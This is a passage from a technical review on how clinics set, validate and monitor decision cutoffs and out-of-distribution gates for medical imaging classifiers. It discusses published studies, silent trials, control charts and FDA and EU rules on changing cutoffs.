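Debeaupuis also penalises unstable choices, where a slightly different tuning sample could move the cutoff and greatly increase the harm. The procedure resamples whole patients to measure how much the cutoff varies, then estimates how much harm a change of that size could do. The basic bound holds without this penalty, so including it makes the bound looser. The penalty is more useful for choosing how to combine patch scores into a patient score, because it favours methods whose results depend less on the particular sample.

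Debeaupuis states that the certificate does not guarantee a successful transfer. A hospital also can't calculate D₁ and D₀ without labelled images of its own, and the sampling error includes a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The certificate is better suited to explaining a failed transfer than to preventing one. In the example with lower scores, staff could tell from the signs of the two differences that the cutoff now misses more disease and raises fewer false alarms, so they should consider lowering it.

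## Cutoffs that send unfamiliar or uncertain images to a person

Most of the methods described so far let the classifier decide every case. A clinic can also add a gate, a rule that sends an image to a person if the image looks unfamiliar or the classifier is unsure about it. Most gates score each image for unfamiliarity or uncertainty and use a second cutoff on that score to decide which images the classifier may handle alone. Like the diagnostic cutoff, this one needs a tuning sample, and a good one is hard to find because nobody can collect a representative sample of images that the clinic does not expect.

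Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, distinguish between using a gate to catch images unlike the training data and using it to catch images the classifier gets wrong. These two groups overlap only partly. A classifier may correctly read an X-ray from a new machine but miss a faint tumour on an X-ray from its home hospital.

### What the gate measures

The simplest gate score is the top class probability, which is the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. With only two classes, a gate at 90% sends an image to a person when its probability of disease is between 10% and 90%. The gate is therefore equivalent to two cutoffs on the probability of disease, and it can't catch an image when the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of at least 90%. If staff already check every positive image, only the lower cutoff changes which images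 they see.

The energy score uses the network's raw outputs, before the network converts them to probabilities. In the form where higher means more familiar, it is

log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + …),

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the outputs for each class. Outputs of 5 and 1 give the same probabilities as outputs of 9 and 5, about 98% and 2%, but the energy scores are 5.02 and 9.02. A low score suggests that no class fits the image well.

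Other gates measure distance in feature space. The features are the numbers that a network computes inside itself to describe an image. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

√[(z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)],

where z holds the image's features, and m and S are the mean and covariance of the features in one class of training images. It counts how many standard deviations separate the image from the class average, allowing for features that vary together. The gate uses the distance to the nearest class.

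A fourth kind of gate compares the predictions of several networks trained for the same task. Its score, called mutual information, is the uncertainty of their average prediction minus the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. If five networks all give a 50% probability of cancer, the score is 0. If they give 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90%, the average is still 50% but the score is 0.29. An image that every network scores near 50% will pass this gate, so the clinic needs another rule for such images.

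### Two ways to set it

One way to set the cutoff is to let through a fixed share of familiar images, often 95%. The developer scores a sample of these images for familiarity and rejects any new image that scores below the sample's 5th percentile. This requires no unfamiliar images and no diagnoses. It limits how many familiar images go back to staff, but not how many unfamiliar images get through.

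The other approach is to collect some unfamiliar images and set the cutoff where it best separates them from familiar ones, for instance where the share of familiar images wrongly flagged equals the share of unfamiliar images missed. The cutoff then depends on which unfamiliar images the developer chose.

If unfamiliar images are rare, most of the images a cutoff rejects will be familiar ones, just as most positive results in screening for a rare disease are false alarms. Suppose 1% of a clinic's images are unfamiliar, and the cutoff rejects 80% of them and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 images, it would reject 80 unfamiliar images and 495 familiar ones, so about 86% of the rejected images would be familiar.

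| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Passed | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 14% of the rejected images are unfamiliar. Staff who find nothing unusual in six out of seven may stop taking the gate seriously. If half of all incoming images were unfamiliar, as in many benchmarks, 94% of the rejected images would be unfamiliar, so a gate can look much more precise in a benchmark than in a clinic.

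### Early tests on photographs

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced a gate called ODIN, which improves on the top class probability in two ways. It divides the network's raw outputs by a large number, typically 1,000, before converting them to probabilities. It also changes each pixel slightly to raise the top probability, which tends to rise more for familiar images.

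One test of ODIN used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with cutoffs set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. On one collection of unfamiliar photographs, ODIN accepted 4.3%, compared with 34.7% for a cutoff based only on the network's highest class probability.

In Liang and colleagues' results, the choice of unfamiliar images used to tune ODIN had a sizeable effect, although they wrote that it appeared to be unimportant. On one test collection, ODIN let through 7.5% of the images with most tuning collections but 14.9% with one of them. The kind of unfamiliar image in the test mattered even more. ODIN let through 47.2% of the images in CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10 but show different things.

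DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, set a cutoff without any unfamiliar images. They gave their network a second output, its confidence. During training, the network could receive part of the correct answer as a hint but incurred a penalty for it, so it learned to output low confidence where it was likely to be wrong. They then used misclassified familiar images in place of unfamiliar ones and chose the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

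The stand-ins worked fairly well. Across three networks, the average of the two error rates was between 9.1% and 10.9% with a gate tuned on real unfamiliar images, and between 10.6% and 12.7% with one tuned on the stand-ins. The stand-ins always gave a stricter gate, which is safer but sends more images to staff. A hospital with labelled images can get stand-ins without collecting more, because they are the images its classifier gets wrong. However, a good classifier provides few of them, and one that is 95% accurate on 400 images provides only 20.

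### Whether one gate works for different unfamiliar images

A clinic has to choose one cutoff before it knows what images it will receive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that benchmarks often evaluate each unfamiliar dataset at the cutoff that works best for it. They compared ODIN with SNGP, a method that accounts for how far an image lies from the training images. For each method, they tried one cutoff that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images and another tuned on CIFAR-100. The last three columns show the share of each unfamiliar dataset that was accepted.

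| Method and gate | Familiar images rejected | Objects (TinyImageNet) | Scenes (LSUN) | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, passing 95% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| ODIN, tuned on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, passing 95% | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SNGP, tuned on CIFAR-100 | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

CIFAR-100 is hard to tell from CIFAR-10, so the gates tuned on it were strict and let through far fewer images from the other collections. They also rejected three to four times as many familiar images. If 1% of a clinic's images were unfamiliar, at most 5% of the images rejected by the tuned ODIN gate would be unfamiliar, even if it caught every one. The hardest collection also differed between the methods. ODIN failed on house numbers, but SNGP detected them easily, so a developer can't judge by eye which unfamiliar images will make the best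 tuning sample.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also propose a measure that rewards a wide gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images, because a small error in setting the cutoff then has little effect. They acknowledge that rescaling the scores changes the measure, although it would not change decisions based on a cutoff set at a percentile of the familiar images' scores.

Dang and colleagues ran a larger test of how to tune a gate. They used three collections of photographs, two networks for each and four gate scores. They tested each combination against nine threats, including new kinds of objects, blurred or brightened images, and images altered deliberately to fool the network. Their gates aimed to catch wrong answers, whether or not the image was unfamiliar. For every test, they compared four tuning samples:

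- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat in the test
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

Adding examples of the expected threat worked best, while adding examples of the other eight threats did not help overall. The extra threats improved the gate under one tuning rule and made it worse under another, and the best gate tuned on familiar images alone did at least as well as the best one tuned with the extra threats. Adding the other threats made results worse even when the sample already contained the expected one. In one example that Dang and colleagues examined closely, the mixed threats' scores were so spread out that one rule set the cutoff much too low and the other set it much too high.

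Their familiar-only sample works like DeVries and Taylor's stand-ins, because the tuning rule separates right from wrong answers on familiar images. Both studies support this as a sensible default for a developer who doesn't know what to expect. A gate tuned this way also beat the usual 95% rule on measures that balance both kinds of error. But that comparison favours stricter gates, and a department with few readers might prefer a rule that caps the number of ordinary images sent back. Dang and colleagues compared average ranks, so their results show which tuning sample tends to do best but not by how much.

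### Medical images

Gates that work on everyday photographs can fail badly on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 gate scores on 14 medical datasets, with classifiers trained on tumour tissue, videos of gallbladder surgery or brain MRI. The table gives averages for unfamiliar images that are fairly similar to the familiar ones, such as images of a different type of tumour. The AUC here measures how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

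| Gate score | AUC | Unfamiliar images let through when 95% of familiar ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, many layers of the network | 0.96 | 12% |
| Distance, one late layer | 0.79 | 51% |
| ODIN | 0.54 | 87% |
| Top class probability | 0.53 | 92% |
| Energy | 0.49 | 92% |

A gate based on top class probability flagged 8% of the unfamiliar images and 5% of the familiar ones, so it was little better than picking at random. One reason is that networks can assign higher probabilities to their labels for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. The surgical classifier gave an average probability of 79% when it recognised a grasper, a surgical tool, in familiar images, but 94% when it labelled instruments as graspers in images of robotic surgery on pigs.

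The many-layer distance looks excellent, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may be misleading. It mainly detects changes in how images were made, and it did much worse on a different tumour type from the same scanner and laboratory. They had also tuned the scores on other images from the same unfamiliar collections. Dang and colleagues' findings suggest that a hospital should expect the cutoff to work less well on a new kind of image.

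Images of the wrong body part are much easier to catch. Hospital image systems sometimes misroute scans to the wrong software. With the brain MRI classifier, both distance scores perfectly separated heart and abdominal scans from brain scans, while the top class probability had an AUC of only 0.78.

Developers can also train a filter on examples of unfamiliar images. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, built one for software that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. This software usually marks something as a tumour even on scans without lung cancer. The filter takes the network's features from regions around the marks and uses a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to judge whether the scan belongs in the lung cancer pipeline. The table shows the share of unsuitable scans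 let through when the cutoff lets 95% of lung cancer scans pass.

| Unsuitable scans | Filter trained on this type | Filter trained on the other three types | Distance score, no unsuitable examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in the lungs | 15.2% | 25.7% | 45.1% |
| Chest scans of COVID-negative patients | 25.5% | 43.2% | 58.5% |
| Kidney cancer | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Healthy pancreas | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% |

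The filter rarely let through scans of other body parts, even types it had not trained on. Other chest diseases were harder to catch, and leaving a type out of training increased the share let through by more than half. The filter still beat the distance score on every type. This is consistent with the finding that assorted out-of-distribution images don't help, because Dang and colleagues used them only to set the cutoff, while Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan used them to build a better score.

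The filter needs few labelled scans. With 20 suitable and 20 unsuitable ones, its average AUC was above 0.90 and it let through less than 30% of unsuitable scans. But 20 familiar scans are too few to set a cutoff. If a hospital set the cutoff at the least familiar of 20 new lung cancer scans, there would be a 12% chance of rejecting more than a tenth of such scans in future. The hospital should use a larger, separate sample, and those scans don't need tumour outlines.

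### Setting the diagnostic cutoff after the gate

A gate changes which images the classifier decides, so it also changes the classifier's sensitivity and specificity at a given cutoff. Suppose a cutoff finds 95 of 100 diseased patients, and a gate then sends 20 of the 100 to a person. If those 20 include four of the five missed cases, the classifier misses only one of the remaining 80, and its sensitivity is 98.8%. The clinic could then raise the cutoff to reduce false alarms.

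A distance gate may instead reject large, obvious tumours because they look least like the typical training image. If the classifier would have correctly flagged all 20 rejected patients, it still misses five of the remaining 80, and its sensitivity falls to 93.8%. A clinic with a 95% target for the classifier would then need a lower cutoff. The clinic can't tell which way the gate will shift sensitivity without checking, so it should set the gate first and then choose the diagnostic cutoff using images that pass.

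Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, followed this order. They trained five networks to distinguish benign from malignant thyroid nodules on TN5000, a public collection of 5,000 ultrasound images. If the networks disagreed too much, the image went to a radiologist. Among the images that passed, they set two cutoffs on the average probability of cancer:

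- Below the lower cutoff, the program suggested no biopsy. At least 98% of these tuning images had to be benign.
- At or above the upper cutoff, it recommended a biopsy. At least 95% of these tuning images had to be malignant.

Images between the two cutoffs also went to a radiologist, so the program decided only 69% of all images, although the gate was meant to pass 80%.

Setting cutoffs after the gate leaves fewer images to set them on. Sadib and colleagues started each of five repetitions with 400 tuning images, and the gate removed about 80. Only a minority of the rest were benign. The lower cutoff ranged from 0.01 to 0.38 across the repetitions and the upper one from 0.55 to 0.92, although the gate was fairly stable. On test images from the same collection, the program cleared 443 nodules, of which 14 were malignant, so 96.8% of the cleared nodules were benign, a little below the 98%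 target.

### What limits a gate

An ideal gate for uncertain images would send all the classifier's errors to a person before any of its correct answers. The thyroid networks misclassified about 11% of images when they had to decide every one, so an ideal gate could remove all their errors by sending only those images to a person.

One way to compare gates is to average the error rate among passing images over every possible share of images passed. For a classifier with this error rate, a random gate would average 11% and an ideal one 0.7%. Sadib and colleagues report 4.5% for disagreement between networks and 3.1% for the top class probability. The top class probability is the simpler score, and it did better here but was nearly useless in the medical benchmark. The task in the thyroid comparison was to find likely errors among familiar images, while the task in the benchmark was to find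 unfamiliar images. A clinic that wants to catch both may need two gates.

Recalibrating the thyroid networks cut their calibration error from 2.9% to 1.4% but did not improve the ranking. The average stayed at about 4.5% because rescaling probabilities does little to change their order.

The error rate among passing images can also make a strict gate look better than it is, because it leaves out how many images staff must read. Suppose two gates each have a 5% error rate among the images they pass. If the first passes 80% of images, its errors affect 4% of all images. If the second passes only 20%, its errors affect 1%, but staff must read four times as many images. A study should therefore report the share of images sent to staff along with the accuracy on the images that pass.

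### A gate at a new source

Sadib and colleagues then applied their program unchanged to 614 images from another public collection, TN3K. The table compares the results on the two collections.

| Images and gate | No biopsy suggested | Biopsy recommended | Sent to a radiologist | Malignant among biopsy recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TN5000, designed to pass 80% | 8.9% | 60.0% | 31.1% | 95.1% |
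| TN3K, designed to pass 80% | 1.0% | 36.0% | 63.0% | 62.4% |
| TN3K, designed to pass 50% | 1.0% | 15.3% | 83.7% | 76.6% |

The gate designed to pass 50% of images passed only 126 of the 614, or 20.5%. The diagnostic cutoffs then sent some of these to a radiologist too. Of the rest, the program cleared six nodules and recommended a biopsy for 94. None of the six was malignant, but with so few cases we can be 95% confident only that at least 61% of the nodules cleared this way are benign.

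The networks ranked the new images much less well, with an AUC of 0.79 instead of 0.94, and the gate appropriately sent most of those images to a person. But the upper cutoff was no longer as reliable as intended on the images that passed. Part of the drop occurred because malignant nodules were less common in TN3K, at 38% compared with 71%. If the program had treated benign and malignant nodules as it did in TN5000, about 83% of its recommendations under the 80% gate would have been for malignant nodules, but only 62% were. The gate therefore let through many images that the classifier handled worse than before.

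In TN3K, loosening the gate to bring this backlog down to the planned workload would have removed much of the protection, because the stricter gate held back images that the program often got wrong. Moving from the 50% policy to the 80% policy added 127 biopsy recommendations, 61 of them for benign nodules.

On tumour tissue, the many-layer distance separated images from new and familiar scanners almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, so a gate based on it would reject nearly every image from a new scanner. A gate based on the top class probability, which had an AUC of 0.53, would let nearly all of them through. Neither gate would fix a diagnostic cutoff that no longer suits the scanner, so when all the images have changed, the clinic needs to correct that cutoff.

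### Weighing safety against work

With no gate and a cutoff of 50%, the thyroid program would have missed 42 of the 236 malignant nodules in TN3K and recommended a biopsy for 162 of the 378 benign ones. With the strict gate, it would have cleared no malignant nodules and recommended a biopsy for 22 benign ones, but radiologists would have had to read 514 of the 614 images. Compared with not using the program, this would have saved them 100 readings but led to 22 unneeded biopsy recommendations.

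When the probabilities are calibrated, the cost rule can be used to decide how many uncertain images to send to a person. Suppose a miss again counts as 20 false alarms, a reading counts as a fifth of a false alarm, and the reading is always right. If a patient's probability of disease is between 1% and 80%, a reading has a lower expected cost than clearing her or calling her positive.

In the worked example with 5% prevalence, staff would read about 4,500 of every 10,000 images. Total harm, measured in false alarms and including the effort of reading, would fall from about 3,100 to about 1,250. If the readers missed 10% of the diseased patients sent to them and raised false alarms for 5% of the healthy ones, the total would be about 2,300. Readers may do worse, because the gate sends them the hardest images. Conformal prediction, described earlier, can limit the classifier's errors but not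 the number of images staff must read.

The calculation also depends on the classifier's probabilities, which can be badly wrong for unfamiliar images. If the classifier wrongly gives an image a probability of 94%, that image falls outside the range sent to staff. A clinic that expects unfamiliar images needs a separate check to detect them, and has to count the familiar images that the check rejects among its drawbacks.

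## Checking a cutoff before and after the classifier goes into use

A cutoff set by any of these methods depends on a prediction of how the classifier will behave on future patients. A clinic can test that prediction first on stored images, then on incoming images with the results hidden from staff, and then throughout the classifier's use.

### Freezing the system and testing it once

The first check takes four steps:

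1. Freeze everything that affects a score, including the model, the image processing, the file format and any averaging of several networks.
2. Write down the target, the rule for choosing the cutoff and the result that will count as a pass.
3. Set the cutoff on one group of local patients.
4. Apply it once to a different group, preferably patients who came later.

Dehbi, Hamou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization*, used a public collection of 27,558 images of single blood cells. They fixed the networks, candidate cutoffs and tie-breaking rule before using the test images. They chose the cutoff that maximised F2, which resembles F1 but gives sensitivity more weight. The deeper of their two networks missed 61 of 2,067 infected cells at the chosen cutoff, compared with 177 at a cutoff of 0.5.

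The test images came from the same collection as the tuning images, so the result is weak evidence about other laboratories. The collection also has no patient identifiers, so cells from one patient may be in both groups. A clinic knows which images belong to which patient and can keep each patient's images in one group.

The pass mark has to be lower than the target sensitivity. Suppose a clinic aims for 95% sensitivity and passes a cutoff if the test gives 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 90%. With 59 diseased patients, this rule allows one miss, and a cutoff with a true sensitivity of 95% would pass only 20% of the time. With 179 diseased patients, it allows 11 misses, and the same cutoff would pass 81% of the time. If a cutoff fails and the clinic adjusts it, the test images have been used for tuning, so the next test needs new patients.

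### A silent trial in Toronto

In a silent trial, the classifier runs on patients as they arrive, and researchers record its outputs without showing them to the staff treating those patients. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that reads kidney ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, which is kidney swelling caused by poor urine drainage. The model predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. The team chose a cutoff to give 90% sensitivity on validation images because a missed obstruction would be especially harmful.

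| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out development images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, age and kidney side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, file format corrected | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first trial, from August to December 2020, the model flagged all 523 kidneys. The team first suspected that differences in the patients were the cause. They were younger than those in the development data (35 weeks on average, compared with 61) and had more obstructions on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped.

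The main cause was a difference in the image files. The development images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, some of them unprocessed. Applying the same processing steps to the new images did not solve the problem, but saving them as JPEGs and reading them back in did. The team then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys.

The alert rate alone would have revealed the first failure within days, without anyone having to wait for a diagnosis. At the development operating point, the model should have flagged about 38% of kidneys. At that rate, the chance of ten flagged kidneys in a row is less than 1 in 10,000.

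Correcting the files restored most of the classifier's ability to rank obstructed kidneys above unobstructed ones. At the cutoff, however, specificity was still only 32%, compared with 69% in development, and sensitivity was well above its target. The cutoff was probably still too low in the second trial, where sensitivity was 97% (confidence interval 93% to 100%). The classifier flagged 46% of the unobstructed kidneys in that trial, and a higher cutoff might have spared some of those infants further tests.

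Kwong and colleagues also report sensitivity above 90% in every patient group they checked. For girls, the published interval runs from 100% to 100%, but it is based on only six obstructed kidneys. All six were classified correctly, so every bootstrap resample also gives 100% and the interval shows no uncertainty. Six correct results out of six support a claim that sensitivity is at least 61%.

A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to alerts, and it leaves some diagnoses unknown. If only the hidden classifier flags a mammogram, nobody investigates, and a real cancer counts as a false alarm until it is diagnosed later. A silent trial can therefore show quickly that the alert rate is wrong, but it takes longer to show that the sensitivity is wrong. Google's live trial, described earlier, followed this pattern.

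### What to measure

The most direct measure of a misplaced cutoff is the gap between target and achieved sensitivity. A gap in either direction matters, since sensitivity above the target usually means needless false alarms. The alert rate shows how much work the cutoff creates and is available the same day.

Unlike these two measures, expected cost weighs misses against false alarms, but it depends on prevalence, which a clinic may know only roughly. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, propose averaging expected cost over a plausible range of prevalence. To predict results at a new prevalence, they reweight diseased and healthy patients as Godau and colleagues do, so they also assume that only prevalence has changed.

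The table applies the idea to two cutoffs from the worked example. It shows total harm per 10,000 patients, measured in false alarms, with each miss counted as 20 false alarms.

| Prevalence | Cutoff 0.355 | Cutoff 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,700 | 2,200 |
| 5% | 3,900 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 4,300 | 4,500 |
| 20% | 4,900 | 7,400 |
| Average, 2% to 10% | 4,000 | 3,400 |
| Average, 5% to 20% | 4,400 | 5,200 |

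The higher cutoff does less harm when prevalence is below about 9%. A clinic that expects a prevalence of 2% to 10% should choose the higher cutoff, and one that expects 5% to 20% should choose the lower one. Harm from a locked cutoff changes linearly with prevalence, so the average harm over an evenly weighted range equals the harm at its midpoint.

Flores and colleagues are mainly interested in classifiers whose probabilities the clinic adjusts to each prevalence. Such a classifier needs accurate probabilities only where the cutoff might fall. If half the patients in the tuning sample were diseased and the clinic's prevalence is between 2% and 10%, the cost rule puts the cutoff between 0.31 and 0.71 on the original scale. Errors in probabilities outside that range would not change any decision, provided the scores stay on the correct side of the range.

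### Why specificity at 95% sensitivity can flatter a classifier

*Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, posted in 2025 and revised in 2026) compared ten published models on 466,135 chest X-rays from 12 datasets in six countries. Its main measure was specificity at 95% sensitivity, calculated for the nine models that give continuous scores. This measure is closer to clinical use than the AUC because it describes the part of the ROC curve where a screening service would operate.

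However, the study appears to have reset the cutoff on each dataset using that dataset's own labels. This guarantees that every model reaches 95% sensitivity, so the results cannot reveal a misplaced cutoff. In the worked example, changing the scanner lowers sensitivity at the locked cutoff to 80%, but specificity at 95% sensitivity stays at 64%.

Having few diseased images also makes results look somewhat better than they are. The CheXpert test images included only about five with a fracture, so reaching 95% sensitivity meant finding all five. A cutoff set at the lowest of the five scores would find, on average, only 83% of fractures in new patients from the same source. It would usually be higher than a cutoff that finds 95%, so the measured specificity would overstate what is possible at 95% sensitivity.

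The measure therefore gives roughly the best result a hospital could achieve by retuning. The best two models had an average specificity of only 37%, and fewer than one in five of the images they flagged had the finding. Locked cutoffs would often have done worse on at least one of the two error rates, which strengthens the study's conclusion that the models are not ready to rule out disease on their own.

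Specificity was also 9 to 15 percentage points lower on hospitals' own datasets than on public ones for three of the leading models. Because the cutoffs were reset each time, this drop must come mostly from poorer separation of diseased and healthy images, and any error from a misplaced cutoff would be additional. Xu and colleagues call for prospective studies of how well fixed cutoffs transfer.

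### Watching the alert rate

Once the classifier is in use, a control chart can show whether the alert rate has changed by more than chance would explain. Staff plot the rate each week between two limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the expected rate:

p ± 3 × √[p(1 − p) / n],

where p is the expected alert rate and n is the number of cases in the week. With an expected rate of 13%, which is what Mia produced in Grampian with its local cutoffs, and 250 cases a week, the standard deviation is 2.13 percentage points. The limits are then about 6.6% and 19.4%. If nothing changes, a chart like this gives a false signal about once in seven years.

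If the rate jumped to 24%, similar to the smallest rate seen after the mammography software upgrade, the first week's rate would have about a 96% chance of exceeding the upper limit. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the rate rose to 16%, only about 7% of weeks would exceed the limit, so detection would take about three months on average.

Each scanner and software version needs its own chart. Suppose a service has five scanners, each with 250 cases a week, and the rate on one rises from 13% to 24% while the others stay at 13%. The pooled rate rises only to 15.2%, which is within the pooled chart's limits of 10.1% and 15.9%, so that chart would signal in only about a quarter of weeks. If the rates on two scanners moved in opposite directions, the changes could cancel out in the pooled rate.

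The chart can miss the most dangerous failure, a fall in sensitivity that barely changes the alert rate. If 250 women are screened each week and 0.8% have cancer, that is about two women with cancer a week. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 45%, the classifier would flag about one fewer woman each week, and the alert rate would fall from 13% to 12.6%. Detecting a change this small with three-sigma limits would take about 78,000 women, or six years of screening at this rate.

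Staff therefore need a second chart, showing the share of confirmed cancers that the classifier flagged. This service would have about 26 cancers a quarter. If the expected sensitivity is 90%, the chart's lower limit is about 72%. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the charted share would drop below that limit in only 13% of quarters, so the fall could easily go unnoticed for a year or two. Charts that add up small deviations over time show a fall sooner, but no chart can make up for the small number of cancers. Pooling cancers across sites that use the same scanner and software would help.

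### Finding the cause of a change

A signal on the chart does not tell staff what changed, and the wrong correction can do more harm than none. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* offers a way to separate a change in prevalence from a change in the images without any new diagnoses. It compares recent images with a labelled reference set:

1. Compare the classifier's outputs on the two sets. Separately, compare the image features computed by a general-purpose network, which learned from everyday photographs without labels.
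2. If either comparison finds a significant difference, estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's outputs.
3. Resample the reference set so that it has this prevalence.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, only prevalence has changed.
5. If it remains, the images have changed. Compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, prevalence has changed as well.

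The method needs both comparisons because a change in prevalence mainly affects the classifier's outputs, while a new scanner mainly affects the general features. With 1,000 chest X-rays, comparing the features alone detected 65% of prevalence shifts but every change in scanner mix or in the balance between men and women. Comparing the outputs as well raised overall detection to nearly 100%.

The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs by resampling public datasets to create known shifts. With 500 images, it correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of changes in the images or patients. When prevalence and the balance of men and women changed together, it was right 75% of the time.

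Some of these shifts were much larger than a screening service would see. Pneumonia, for example, rose from 4% of the chest X-rays to 20% or 30%. The mammography test used breast density, not cancer, as the label. A rise in breast cancer from 0.8% to 1.2% would mean only two more cases among 500 women, a change no method could detect reliably.

The method in step 5 could also report two causes when there is only one, because a scanner that lowers every score can look like a fall in prevalence in the classifier's outputs. Nor can it distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients, and score alignment suits only a new scanner. The researchers suggest adding records such as patients' ages and scanner types, which staff should check first anyway.

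### Who may change the cutoff

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) divides the possible responses between developers and the hospitals that use the system. Developers can retrain the model, change its cutoff or revise its intended use. Hospitals generally can't modify the system, but they can add human checks, stop using it on certain patients or withdraw it. The cutoff may need tuning for a particular site after installation, so hospitals and developers have to share what they find.

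Their audit starts by listing what could go wrong and ranking each risk by severity and likelihood. The auditors then examine individual errors, test patient groups separately and try inputs likely to cause failure. In an audit of the hip-fracture network described earlier, the error rate was 2.5% overall but 50% in patients with abnormal bones or joints. Moving the cutoff would be a poor fix for a problem confined to one group, and the auditors considered excluding patients with deformities from the network's intended use.

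Liu and colleagues also describe "hard stop" thresholds, which are minimum performance levels agreed in advance. If performance falls below one, the hospital stops using the system immediately, so staff don't have to argue about whether to stop while the system is failing. However, sensitivity can be measured only as diagnoses arrive, which limits how quickly a hard stop based on it can take effect.

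In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which presumably includes a large change to the cutoff. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely effects. With an approved plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

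Under the earlier version of FDA's guidance (2024), changes can apply to every device on the market or only to particular sites, but the plan should state which local conditions justify a site-specific change. The plan should also set acceptance criteria beforehand, and a change that fails them must not go ahead. FDA also asks how the manufacturer will check that a gain in sensitivity doesn't reduce specificity too much, and whether it can return devices to the previous version. In the guidance, "tuning data" means images used to choose between trained models, not the sample used to set a cutoff.

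A plan for a mammography classifier could require a new cutoff after the X-ray unit's software is upgraded. It would specify how many recent examinations and confirmed cancers to collect, the rule for choosing the cutoff, and the test the cutoff must pass on separate patients. The manufacturer would have to follow the plan exactly. In one of the guidance's examples, a company retrains its model as planned but uses a different reference standard for the diagnoses, so it needs a new submission.

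These rules may soon change. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. Hospitals that build their own classifiers are a separate problem because they are both developer and user. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, instead of treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

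The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the provision covers a new cutoff for an otherwise fixed model.

Reporting guidelines call for researchers to explain their cutoffs. STARD 2015, a checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, calls for the definition of each cutoff, the reason for it, and whether the researchers fixed it beforehand or explored several. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for prediction models, calls for an explanation of how they identified any thresholds. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, which cover clinical trials, require an analysis of the system's errors. Researchers can comply with a reporting rule and still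 choose their cutoff on the test images, as long as they disclose it.

### One locked cutoff or recurring local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that good results on a few outside datasets can't show that a model will work everywhere. Researchers often choose those datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. They propose recurring local validation instead, in which each hospital tests the model on its own past data, runs it silently, and repeats the evaluation over time.

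Their argument is strongest for models that use information about how a hospital works, such as those that predict which patients will be readmitted. They write that if such a model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. Images depend less on local routines, but the failures in mammography and kidney ultrasound show that scanner software and file formats can matter just as much.

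Youssef and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning the model on data from the silent phase. Fine-tuning changes the model's scores, so the hospital would have to set the cutoff again and test it on patients whose data was not used for fine-tuning or for choosing the cutoff.

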